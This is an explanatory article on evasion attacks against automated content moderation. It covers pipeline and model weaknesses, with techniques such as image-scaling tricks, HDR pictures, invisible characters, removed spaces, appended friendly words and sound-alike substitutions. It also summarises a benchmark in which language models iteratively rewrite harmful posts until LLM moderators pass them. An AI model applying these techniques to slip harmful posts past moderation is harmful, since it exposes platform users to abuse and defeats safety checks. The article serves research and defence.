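# Evasion attacks on automated content moderation: weaknesses in the pipeline and in the model

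## How does an automated moderation system decide about a post?

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a platform's rules and acting on posts that break them. There are too many posts for people to check them all. *Captcha Attack* (Conti, Pajola and Tricomi, 2022) reports that Facebook's users posted about 150,000 photos a minute in 2021. Looking at violent or hateful posts can also harm reviewers. Software therefore makes the first check, and for most posts probably the only one. Someone can exploit this with an evasion attack, altering a forbidden post so that the software passes it while people can still see or read the forbidden content.

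The software is a chain of programs called the moderation pipeline. Only one of them, the classifier, is a trained model that judges content. The others prepare the material for the classifier or act on its result.

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a neighbour at a bus stop with the caption "guess who". The user has also written "somebody should break his legs" across the bottom of the photo.

### From the upload to the numbers

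The photo arrives as a compressed file, which a decoder unpacks into a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. Providers set limits at this point. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists six accepted image formats, a maximum file size of 4 MB and dimensions from 50 by 50 to 7,200 by 7,200 pixels. If the file is an animation, Microsoft's service for pictures with text analyses only the first frame, although viewers see all of them. So the human view (what a person sees when the post is displayed) can differ from the machine input (what the classifier receives) even without an attack.

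The system then resizes the image, because many image classifiers accept only one, fairly small size. Shrinking a phone photo from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 224 by 224, a common size, reduces 12 million pixels to about 50,000, so each pixel in the small picture represents roughly 240 in the original.

The threat on the pavement is still only pixels in an image, so optical character recognition (OCR) has to find the letters and turn them into characters before a text classifier can judge it. Not every pipeline includes this step. In Microsoft's service, the developer switches OCR on or off. When it is on, the service recognises at most 1,000 characters per image and discards the rest.

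The pipeline now has two pieces of text, the caption and the extracted words. It may clean them up by removing stray spaces, changing capitals to lower case and converting unusual characters to standard ones, though systems differ a good deal in how much they clean. A tokeniser then splits the text into units and looks up a number for each. Common words usually stay whole, while a rarer one such as "kneecapping" might become "knee", "capp" and "ing".

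Together, these steps are called preprocessing. Some attacks make preprocessing lose or replace the forbidden content, while others leave it in the machine input and mislead the classifier.

### From the numbers to a score

In its simplest form a text classifier adds up weights. Each token has one, positive if the token points towards forbidden content and negative if it points away. The classifier adds the weights of the tokens present to a fixed starting value, and a formula squeezes the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

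score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A toy classifier might start at −3 and give "break" a weight of 2, "legs" 1.5, "his" 0.5 and the other words in the threat 0. The total is 1, which gives a score of 0.73. If "healing" has a weight of −2 and the remaining words 0, "the break in his legs is healing" totals −1 and scores 0.27. Real classifiers are neural networks with a vast number of weights, in which the effect of a word depends on the words around it. Image classifiers do similar arithmetic on pixel values, through many layers.

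In the traditional method described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers collect thousands of pieces of content, labelled safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the classifier learns weights that separate the two groups. Because it never receives the policy itself, the classifier infers the rule from whatever features distinguish the unsafe examples from the safe ones. An attacker may be able to change those features without changing what a reader understands.

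Providers report the result in different ways. OpenAI's service returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. In the worked example in OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. Amazon's image service, Rekognition, scores confidence from 0 to 100 and by default returns only labels at 50 or above, according to AWS's *ModerationLabel*. Google Cloud's SafeSearch returns words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", according to *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*. The 0-to-7 scale in Microsoft's *Harm categories* rates how serious the consequences of showing the content would be, not how sure the model is.

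The pipeline turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 might flag 90 of the forbidden posts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, is then 5%. With a threshold of 0.8, it might flag 70 forbidden posts and 99 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1%. The higher threshold wrongly flags 396 fewer harmless posts but misses 20 more forbidden ones.

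At the lower threshold, only 5% of harmless posts are flagged, but harmless posts are so much more common than forbidden ones that about 85% of the flags are mistakes. A platform therefore can't respond to every new evasion by lowering the threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, while a better classifier can reduce both.

How good this trade-off is depends on the category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports, for text alone, a figure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of forbidden items caught, across all thresholds. A perfect classifier would get 1, and the service gets 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, where the words on the bus-stop photo would probably belong. These figures date from the model's release in September 2024. A threshold can also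 become outdated, since OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. AWS advises its customers to start from a threshold of 50 and compare predictions with human labels on a test set.

### After the score

According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), the company uses one model to predict whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system to decide whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Platforms can also put a "sensitive" label over a post, so that users have to agree before they see it.

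*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual system as tiered. Software screens everything, and people may review the cases where the software is unsure. People also make some of the weightier decisions. Meta is shifting more enforcement to AI, but staff will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*.

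The weakness of the tiers is that a forbidden post with a confidently low score isn't sent to a reviewer as a doubtful case. It stays up unless a user reports it, and Conti and colleagues point out that by the time someone does, it may already have harmed the people who saw it. Random checks can find some of these posts. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describes sending reviewers either predictions below a set confidence or a random percentage of predictions.

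Many platforms also compare uploads with content they have already removed. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from a professional association for moderation staff, calls this method similarity learning. Evading it is a separate subject.

### What current services cover

A platform can build its own classifiers or send posts to a commercial service. Text classifiers are the oldest kind now in use. One of the best known, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit, will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Image classifiers check pictures for nudity, violence and similar content. Multimodal services accept both text and pictures, and the newest approach gives a general-purpose model the written policy along with the post.

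Judging a post's words and picture together can catch harm that neither shows alone. Microsoft gives the example of an ordinary photo of a person with Parkinson's disease, with text about somebody who "friended and unfriended" the writer 45 times in 15 seconds. The combination mocks a disability, and Microsoft rates it as medium-severity hate.

Moderation services differ in which categories of content they cover. The table below relies for Amazon's categories on *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026), which tested the image services of Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

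| Service | What it takes in | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, text | Up to 10,000 characters at a time | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm |
| Google Cloud, SafeSearch | Images | Adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy content |
| Amazon Rekognition | Images | A three-level list that includes nudity, sexual activity, graphic violence and self-harm (Alecci and colleagues) |
| OpenAI, omni-moderation | Text and images | Thirteen categories for text, six of them also for images |
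| Microsoft, image with text | One image, with up to 1,000 characters of attached text | The same four categories as its text service |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | Text and a written policy | Whatever the policy describes |

The OpenAI service in the table is built on GPT-4o, a general model that handles both text and images, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. The service accepts pictures, but seven of its thirteen categories apply only to text. These are harassment, hate and illicit advice, each with a more violent or threatening variant, and sexual content involving minors. A picture sent without text gets a score of 0 in all seven.

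So if the site submits the bus-stop photo alone, its score for threatening harassment is 0, however legible the words are. The photo might still score high for violence, a category that does accept images. But for the service to assess the words as harassment, the site has to extract them with its own OCR and submit them as text. The 0 is easy to misread because it looks the same as the score of a picture that the service checked and found harmless.

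A coverage gap is a kind of content that no part of the pipeline examines. Google's SafeSearch has one for hate, which is not among its five categories. Coverage can also be weaker in some languages. Microsoft trained and tested its main models on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others.

Models that read a policy aren't limited to fixed categories, because a platform can write any rule, such as one about cheating on a games forum, and change it without retraining the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* notes that the gpt-oss-safeguard models are text-only, but a general multimodal model can receive a policy and a picture in the same way.

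Reasoning from the policy takes time and computing power. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the content they flag to its slower reasoning model, so anything they miss never reaches that model. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI has also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a model that reasons from the policy.

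### Measuring an attack

Researchers usually report an attack success rate:

attack success rate = attacked items that the moderator passes / all attacked items

The attack success rate depends on which items are counted. Suppose a moderator receives 100 harmful pictures, flags 60 and misses 40. An attacker then alters all 100. Of the 60 flagged before, 30 now pass, and the 40 missed before still pass. The attack success rate is 70% (70 out of 100) if it counts all harmful pictures, but 50% (30 out of 60) if it counts only those flagged before the attack. An alteration that changed no decisions would score 40% by the first count and 0% by the second.

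Alecci and colleagues use the second count. The choice matters little for their 1,000 pornographic images, because OpenAI's service flagged 912 of them before any alteration. It matters far more for their 3,010 images from the UnsafeBench collection, of which the service flagged 704. The collection includes images labelled safe, and some of its labels may be wrong. Because the researchers start from the 704, they don't have to settle which of the other 2,306 the service should have flagged.

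But that count leaves out everything the moderator misses even without an attack. Conti and colleagues divide by all tests, which suits their purpose, since they wanted to know, among other things, whether image services take account of words in pictures at all. A service that ignores those words would flag nothing before the attack, so the second count would require dividing by zero. Both figures are valid, but a percentage from one study can't be compared directly with a percentage from the other.

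Neither count measures whether people can still make out the content. A picture blurred until it is unrecognizable will pass most moderators, but that would not be considered an evasion. Yang and colleagues therefore had people read their altered texts. Alecci and colleagues measured numerically how similar the altered images were to the originals, for the alterations whose strength they could vary.

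Results also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can calculate which small change to a pixel or a word lowers the score most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can learn only from the system's answers. With the toy classifier above, an attacker who sees scores can tell how much "legs" counts, because deleting it from the threat drops the score from 0.73 to 0.38. If the system returned only "flagged" or "passed" at a threshold of 0.5, deleting "legs" and deleting "break" would look equally effective, though "break" weighs more.

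A no-box attacker has no access to the model or its answers, and so must rely on alterations that tend to work against moderation systems in general or on practice against a substitute model. Public moderation services give black-box access to anyone who signs up. An attacker learns less from a social network's in-house system, often only whether the post stays up, and each failed attempt can put the account at risk. Alecci and colleagues call their study black-box because they queried the services to measure the results, but some of their alterations, such as turning a picture grey, require no answers from the target, so a no-box attacker could use them too.

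## How does an attack on the pipeline differ from an attack on the model?

The toy classifier scored the threat on the bus-stop photo at 0.73, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. The user could reword the threat as "somebody should make sure he never walks again". OCR would extract every word, but if all of them have a weight of 0, the total stays at its starting value of −3, which gives a score of 0.05. The user could instead keep the wording but draw the letters so that they bend along the kerb and partly fade into the paving. People can still read them, but the OCR can't. The classifier then receives only the caption, "guess who", and the score is again 0.05.

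Both posts are published with the same score, but the classifier made a mistake only on the reworded threat, which reached it intact. The post with altered letters reached it as two harmless words, which it classified correctly.

For an uploaded file x, let h(x) be the human view, m(x) the machine input and f the classifier, which turns the machine input into a verdict. An evasion succeeds when

h(x) is forbidden, and f(m(x)) = "safe".

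In a model attack, the preprocessed input m(x) still contains the forbidden content, but the model f misclassifies it. In a pipeline attack, preprocessing loses the forbidden content or replaces it with something else, so f may classify m(x) correctly.

A reviewer can usually tell which of the two has happened by looking only at m(x), the shrunken picture or the extracted text. If the reviewer would remove the post on that evidence, the content reached the classifier and the classifier got it wrong. Some cases fall in between. If the OCR turns "break his legs" into "brcak hls lcgs", some reviewers and classifiers would guess the meaning and others wouldn't.

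A coverage gap is the extreme case of a pipeline attack, in which nothing examines the content. If a site runs no OCR, a user can post an image of a threat in clear capitals. Conti and colleagues call this an "unimplemented detection case". They found that Amazon's and Microsoft's image services passed all the researchers' pictures of plainly typed offensive words.

### The perfect-classifier test

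An attack is a pipeline attack if it would still work even if the classifier never made a mistake. Otherwise, it is a model attack.

Image-scaling attacks alter selected pixels so that a picture turns into a different one when the system shrinks it. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) argues that these attacks would work even if neural networks were robust against adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), because the shrunken picture can be a perfect image of something else. In the paper's example, people see a cat at full size but the network receives a picture of a dog, so "dog" is the correct answer for the image it was given.

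The same holds for photos that store extra data for high-dynamic-range (HDR) screens, which can show brighter highlights than ordinary screens. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* that a correct verdict on the standard version doesn't establish that the HDR version is safe.

"Never erred" must mean that the classifier makes no mistakes at its assigned task. A perfect nudity detector would correctly find no nudity in a picture of a typed death threat, and the threat would pass because no component is assigned to read the text. If the platform sent the same picture to a multimodal model with instructions to look for threats, and the model passed it, the model would have made a mistake. Whether the picture is an attack on the pipeline or on the model therefore depends on the system as well as the file.

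The test also shows how much a better classifier could help. In an invented example, a forum receives 1,000 pictures containing forbidden text. The OCR fails on 700 and reads the other 300 correctly. The classifier misses 30 of those 300, so a better one could catch at most 30 more pictures.

| | Lost before the classifier | Missed by the classifier | Total that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline as it is | 700 | 30 | 730 |
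| With a perfect classifier | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| With perfect OCR and the old classifier | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A perfect classifier would lower the number of evasions only from 730 to 700. Perfect OCR would lower it to 100 if the classifier still missed one text in ten. The classifier may miss more than that, since people who alter their lettering to evade OCR may also alter their wording to evade the classifier.

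The classifier catches 90% of the texts that reach it, but the pipeline as a whole catches 27%, so testing the classifier by itself would hide the problem.

### When part of the pipeline is a trained model

OCR is itself a trained model in most current systems, so an attack on it can be both a model attack and a pipeline attack. When someone draws letters that the OCR misreads, this is a model attack on the OCR, because the OCR received the letters and made an error. It is also a pipeline attack on the moderation system, because the text classifier never receives the words and couldn't catch them even if it were perfect. A perfect OCR would stop the attack.

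Whether an attack counts as one on the pipeline or on the model depends on which model f stands for, so f is best reserved for the classifier that judges whether content is forbidden. Where a fast classifier filters posts for a slower one, as at OpenAI, f includes both, because both judge content. Conti and colleagues drew a similar line when they sorted disguised posts on Instagram. They classed distorted letters and busy backgrounds as OCR failures, and slang, typos and look-alike symbols as classifier failures.

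Gmail's malware detection is a tested example of the same overlap. Some of its scanners specialise in one type of file, and a trained model called Magika helps to decide which scanner gets each attachment. Magika reads only the first 512, middle 512 and last 512 bytes of a file. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, could calculate which bytes to change because Google had published the exact model it was using. They changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as those in comments. Across seven common file types, changing 13 bytes made Magika misjudge the type in 90% of cases.

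A PDF containing malware could then go to a scanner for Windows programs, which could miss the malware even if it worked perfectly on Windows programs. The researchers attacked a model, but the effect on Gmail was the same as that of an attack on the pipeline.

They also tested the whole system by sending a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, and it arrived. This shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. They used one file, chosen because popular antivirus scanners had missed it, and had to remove its extension and get it past simpler file-type checks.

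### Programs that read one file differently

Antivirus researchers described this kind of weakness long before the Gmail study. In 2012 Jana and Shmatikov, in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, tested 36 scanners with five simple viruses. They changed only the parts of each file that describe its type or layout, not the virus code. They found 45 ways to make a scanner misread a file that the intended program still opened correctly, and every scanner was vulnerable to some of them.

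Jana and Shmatikov called the problem a "semantic gap" between how the detector handles a file and how the user's computer does. In effect, they applied the perfect-classifier test when they argued that more elaborate detection would be just as vulnerable, because a scanner has to work out a file's type and structure before it can look for a virus.

The problem persists in ZIP archives, a format also used to package office documents and Android apps. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 programs and libraries that unpack ZIP files, written in 19 programming languages. Almost every pair interpreted the contents of some archives differently. The specification is imprecise, so two programs can both follow it and still extract different contents. The researchers used such differences to get files past email security gateways.

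PDFs leave even more room for programs to interpret the same file differently. A PDF stores text as codes. One part of the file maps each code to the shape that appears on the page, and another can map it to a character so that people can search and copy the text. The standard doesn't require the two to match, so a page can show an R where a program that extracts the text gets an A.

The extracted text can also be in a different order from the text on the page. Suppose a page shows six words in two columns, meant to be read across in rows as A B, C D, E F. If the file stores the left column first, a simple extractor returns A C E B D F, which includes every visible word but changes the sentence.

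Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, catalogued 25 such gaps between the displayed page and the extracted text. They tested seven commercial services that let people give PDFs to a language model, and each was exposed to between 12 and 21 of the gaps. They studied documents that mislead an AI assistant, such as a contract whose summary contradicts the visible page, so the figures aren't evasion rates for moderators. But a moderator that extracts text from PDFs in the same way has the same weakness.

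They also define what makes a pipeline faithful, and the definition applies to moderation too. Extraction is sound if it adds nothing important that the page doesn't show. It is complete if it leaves out nothing that would change the outcome of the task, which for a moderator is the verdict. The letters on the kerb break completeness, because the threat is missing from the machine input. A file that replaces the threat with a recipe breaks both completeness and soundness.

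### What the attacker has to know

A pipeline attack requires knowledge of the software around the model, which is often easier to get than knowledge of the model. According to Quiring and colleagues, an attacker using image scaling has to know the scaling method and the size of the scaled-down image, but nothing about the classifier or its training data. Common image libraries offer only a few scaling methods, so the attacker can find the right one in a few attempts.

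Some pipeline attacks don't require even that. Shen and colleagues built their HDR pictures without querying the target. All six moderation services they tested passed all 100 sexual images, though the same services had flagged each image when it was the only version in the file. In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) inserted invisible characters into hateful tweets without prior knowledge of the models behind 12 commercial text services. The characters affected 11 of the services, eight of them strongly, though some of the 12 did jobs other than moderation, such as translation.

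Attacks on the model vary more, from altering content without any access to the model (no-box) to calculating changes from its internals (white-box). A black-box attacker may need many answers from the target, and each flagged query can put the account at risk. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) therefore argues that researchers should count flagged queries as well as total queries. Existing attacks that rely only on the target's decisions looked much less practical by that measure, because many of their queries get flagged.

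Preprocessing can also make an attack on the model harder. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) found in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* that putting one preprocessing step before a classifier made leading query-based attacks up to seven times less effective. Most preprocessing steps turn many different uploads into the same model input. If shrinking a photo discards the pixels the attacker just changed, the model returns the same answer as before and the query is wasted.

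An attacker who accounts for the shrinking can exploit it. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes an attack that targets the scaling step and the classifier together, and reports that most existing defences against image-scaling attacks fail to stop it. Combined attacks like this are harder to categorise. If the shrunken picture still shows the forbidden content, a perfect classifier would catch it, so by the test the attack is on the model, even though a weakness in the pipeline made it easier.

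### Where an attack works and who notices

A pipeline attack works on other systems that run the same software, whatever model they use. Liu and Ming found that the same model could receive different text from the same PDF depending on whether the file came through a web chat or a programming interface. The software that read the file mainly determined which gaps a service was exposed to. Antivirus scanners differed just as widely, since some of the tricks that Jana and Shmatikov reported worked on only one scanner and another worked on 35 of the 36.

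An attack on one model also works on others that have learned similar features, though usually less often. Nasr and colleagues prepared files against one version of Magika by changing ten bytes, which succeeded about 90% of the time against that version and 35% of the time against another trained in the same way from a different random start. Preparing the files against several substitute models at once brought the success rate on a model the attacker didn't have closer to that of a direct attack.

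People are more likely to notice a model attack than a pipeline attack, because the altered pixels or words are part of what they see. The attacker has to change enough to mislead the classifier while keeping the content recognisable. A pipeline attack can avoid this trade-off. Invisible characters take up no width, so, as Pajola and Conti point out, an attacker can insert any number of them without making the text harder to read. Some pipeline attacks are visible, however, such as the oddly drawn letters in the bus-stop photo.

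Many pipeline attacks can fail because the human view h(x) depends on the viewer's software. Someone with an ordinary screen sees only the harmless version of Shen and colleagues' pictures, and a platform that converts uploads to the standard format removes the forbidden version for everyone. An image-scaling attack depends on people seeing the picture at its original size. If the site shows them the same shrunken copy that it gives the classifier, they see the harmless picture too. By contrast, a reworded threat reads the same on any device.

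### Who can repair it

Only whoever trains the classifier can correct its errors, and more than a decade of research has not produced a complete remedy for adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues therefore tried to make attacks on Magika harder, not impossible. An attacker with large resources has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time against their defended version, which Google has deployed in Gmail. The details of that version remain secret.

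Some pipeline weaknesses have much better fixes. A platform can switch to a scaling method that gives every pixel equal weight, without retraining anything. Quiring and colleagues found that their defences held even against attackers who knew exactly how the defences worked. They called this a rare success in the field and attributed it to the structure of image scaling, which, unlike a neural network, is simple enough to analyse fully. Pajola and Conti could also prevent their own attack with a simple check of the incoming text.

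However, these repairs don't reveal who is attacking. To act against the accounts behind manipulated pictures, a platform would need to detect the pictures. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) develops separate methods for this.

Disagreements between file readers are much harder to eliminate. Each one may be easy to fix, but Jana and Shmatikov estimated that antivirus scanners had thousands. To eliminate them all, a scanner would have to reproduce the behaviour of every program that might open the file, including its bugs and its tolerance for damaged files. That behaviour also changes between versions. Filters for hidden text don't solve the problem for PDFs, since some of the gaps Liu and Ming describe involve no hidden text.

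The repair may also depend on someone else. A forum that buys moderation as a service can't change how the service decodes a picture, and the service can't change what a phone displays. Shen and colleagues had to report their findings to moderation services, social media platforms, phone makers and the maintainers of open-source software. One large platform confirmed the problem, rated it high severity and paid them a reward.

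A more general approach is to derive the machine's input from what people see, using the same software they use. Carmony, Zhang and colleagues did something similar for malware research in *Extract Me If You Can*, building a reference tool that extracts scripts from PDFs by tapping into Adobe Reader. A moderator could render each page as an image and run OCR on it. The text encoded in the file would then no longer matter, although attackers could target the OCR instead. The method also has to cover every page. Liu and Ming found a web chat service that seemed to use rendered pages for short PDFs, but text extracted from the file reappeared when the PDF was longer.

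## How do misspelling and rewording get past text classifiers?

In the bus-stop example, rewording the whole threat got it past the toy classifier. This is a model attack, as are misspelling words, adding friendly ones, using slang and swapping in words that sound alike.

### How small changes move a score

A milder example is the comment "you useless turnip" on a site that forbids insults. The toy classifier starts at −3 and adds 0.5 for "you", 2.5 for "useless" and 1.5 for "turnip". The total is 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82, above the threshold of 0.5. Suppose the writer then adds "love", "hugs" and "sunshine", one at a time. Each has a weight of −1 because it appeared mostly in harmless training examples.

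| Comment | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| you useless turnip | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| you useless turnip love | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| you useless turnip love hugs | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| you useless turnip love hugs sunshine | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The comment passes after the second friendly word, although the insult is still there in full.

Adding neutral words can also help an insult get past a classifier that averages the word weights instead of summing them. The three words of the insult have an average weight of 1.5. Adding six words about the weather, each with a weight of 0, lowers the average to 0.5.

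Misspelling a word removes its positive weight. If the classifier doesn't recognise "usleess", the word adds nothing to the score, which drops to 0.27. Typing "ewes less" has the same effect, since both words are normal in a post about sheep. New slang gets through because the training data is older. If that data contains "parsnip" only in recipes, the classifier will give "you total parsnip" a score of 0.08. The insult "the committee looks so much cleverer when he stays at home" contains no weighted words, so it scores 0.05.

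Neural networks use context, but a trivial change can still make them misclassify a comment. In an example from *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), a classifier flagged a comment that likened someone's "observations" to those of "most imbeciles", but passed it when "terms" replaced "observations", even though the insult remained.

### The early attacks on Perspective

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, attacked Perspective, then a new comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. They took nine rude sentences from the service's demonstration website and altered the offensive words by hand. They doubled or swapped letters, put a dot inside a word or spaced its letters out. They had no access to the model beyond its scores.

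The original sentences scored between 79% and 91% for toxicity, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. Swapping two letters in "stupid" lowered the score of "It's stupid and wrong" from 89% to 17%. An alteration that worked in one sentence usually worked in others, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of them.

Nine hand-picked sentences can't show how often such attacks succeed, and Perspective handled random misspellings somewhat better. But the researchers also tried the reverse, adding "not" to the same sentences, and "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%, which suggests that the score depended heavily on the presence of "stupid", even when the sentence negated it.

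A year later Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, ran a larger test. They rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from published research, trained on Wikipedia comments or tweets, and altered the hateful test items automatically in six ways. These were typos, digits in place of letters, extra spaces, missing spaces, and two kinds of added words. They reported F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of forbidden items caught):

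F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A misspelled word still shares many short runs of characters with the original, but a classifier that reads whole words may not recognise it at all. Two of the seven classifiers read text as short runs of characters, and typos lowered their F1 (where 1 is a perfect score) from 0.75 to 0.60 and 0.55. The other five read whole words and mostly did worse, with one falling from 0.76 to 0.27.

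Removing all the spaces turned each comment into one unknown word for the word-based classifiers, and their F1 fell to 0.01 or less. This is a pipeline attack by the perfect-classifier test, because no classifier could judge a comment from a marker for "unknown". Invisible characters and unusual layouts can also make the software that splits text lose words.

Both kinds of classifier perform worse when words are added to a comment. Appending 10 to 50 common English words to each comment lowered the scores of the two character-based classifiers to 0.48 and 0.50. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers judging a comment by its predominant content, even though a single hateful sentence makes a comment hateful however much pleasant text surrounds it.

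Their simplest attack removed the spaces and added the word "love". It reduced the F1 of the word-based classifiers to 0.01 or less and that of the character-based ones to 0.52 and 0.55. They also tried it on Perspective, using Hosseini's nine sentences. Jigsaw had evidently updated the model, because the 2017 alterations now scored between 0.38 and 0.94. With "love", all nine scored 0.37 or less, which Perspective labelled "unlikely to be considered toxic".

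The seven classifiers were research models of types that large language models have since overtaken. Jigsaw rebuilt Perspective in 2022 around a model that reads raw bytes instead of looking words up in a fixed vocabulary. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, reported that the new model matched or beat strong alternatives on disguised text, and called work against deliberate attacks "ongoing". Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found serious failures in several categories of toxic language. Jigsaw is now closing the service, saying that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

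### Indirect and disguised wording

Friendly words also lower scores when nobody is trying to evade the classifier. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to the text moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. They hid words from each service to measure how much each word changed the score. In ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate speech, "lucky" was among the five words that contributed most to three of the services missing hateful texts.

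The services missed between a third and three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen. On longer comments with open hostility, they missed between 2% and 28%. Google's service missed only 2% of these, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless comments.

Two of the researchers then read 1,086 of the missed texts to work out why the services had missed them. Depending on the service, they attributed 19% to 28% to implicit hate, 8% to 15% to unfamiliar or roundabout names for the targeted group, 4% to 9% to positive words, and at most 3% to unusual spelling. The spelling figure depends on how many misspellings the collections contained, and nobody had compiled them to test misspelling, so it doesn't show that misspelling has stopped working. The audit covered only English and ended the month before OpenAI released its omni-moderation model.

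Chinese gives writers far more ways to disguise words by sound, because many characters are pronounced the same or nearly the same. A comment that reads "this building is sheltered from the wind" sounds much like "this idiot has gone crazy". For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 real comments with such substitutions from RedNote, a Chinese social network. Half were offensive, and the rest were harmless typing errors or wordplay, such as "88", pronounced "ba ba", for "bye-bye".

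Seven language models judged the comments, in most cases after being warned to expect sound-alikes. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with an F1 of 0.672. It wrongly flagged 19 of the 250 harmless comments and missed 114 of the 250 offensive ones. Comments that used Latin letters were much easier to judge than those that replaced one Chinese character with another. A Latin abbreviation looks out of place in a Chinese sentence, but replacing characters can produce a phrase that makes sense, such as "the building sheltered from the wind".

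GPT-4o missed more offensive comments when asked to explain its reasoning first, 157 instead of 141. In the case of the building, it reasoned carefully but settled on the literal meaning. When the researchers also supplied the text's pronunciation in Latin letters, it missed 125 but wrongly flagged nine harmless comments instead of six. These models are now old. The study also has no undisguised versions of the comments for comparison, so some of the misses may have nothing to do with sound.

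Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) also use pronunciation in *Breaking the Cloak!*. Their method searches a post for stretches of text that sound like entries in a list of toxic words. It needs no retraining and did better than earlier methods on two Chinese datasets.

### Rewriting over several rounds

All of these tests use a fixed set of texts, but someone whose post gets blocked can reword it and try again. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. It starts with 5,002 Chinese posts that got past moderation on real platforms until users reported them. The posts cover pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that lures people to outside contacts. The researchers sorted them into 229 groups of 5 to 25 posts with similar content and disguises.

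For each group, a language model rewrites every post according to a shared set of instructions. The moderator, also a language model, passes or blocks each version and gives a reason. A third model compares each version with the original and rates from 1 to 5 how much of the harmful meaning a person could still recover. A fourth analyzes the failures and proposes revised instructions, which the system keeps only if the group's overall result improves. The process runs for 12 rounds.

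A rewrite counts as a success if it passes the moderator and gets a rating of at least 3. If four rewrites all pass with ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 1, the success rate is 75%. Without the minimum rating, a rewrite that turned a gambling advert into a harmless remark could count as a success.

The researchers tested 13 moderators, seven of them large models that were current at the time.

| Moderator | Missed before rewriting | Success rate after 12 rounds |
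|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The success rate against the six smaller moderators averaged 91.2%. This rate counts every post, including those the moderator missed from the start. Even if all the missed posts still passed, the large models must have let through at least 42 of every 62 posts they had caught before, about 68%. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, at 62.5% on average, and pornography the easiest, at 91.7%.

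Unlike most users of a social network, the attacker in this experiment receives the moderator's reasons and can make unlimited failed attempts. However, 49% to 55% of rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini also succeeded against another of the three without further changes.

Results also depend heavily on the model that does the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached 73.0% and the smaller Qwen3-32B reached 39.9%. GPT-5.5 reached only 12.3%, mainly because it refused most requests, answered with a warning or wrote something harmless instead.

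### Is it still the same message?

Heavy rewriting can change a message so much that it no longer breaks the rules, in which case "safe" is the correct label. The remark about the committee is still an insult, but a site that bans only name-calling would have no reason to remove it.

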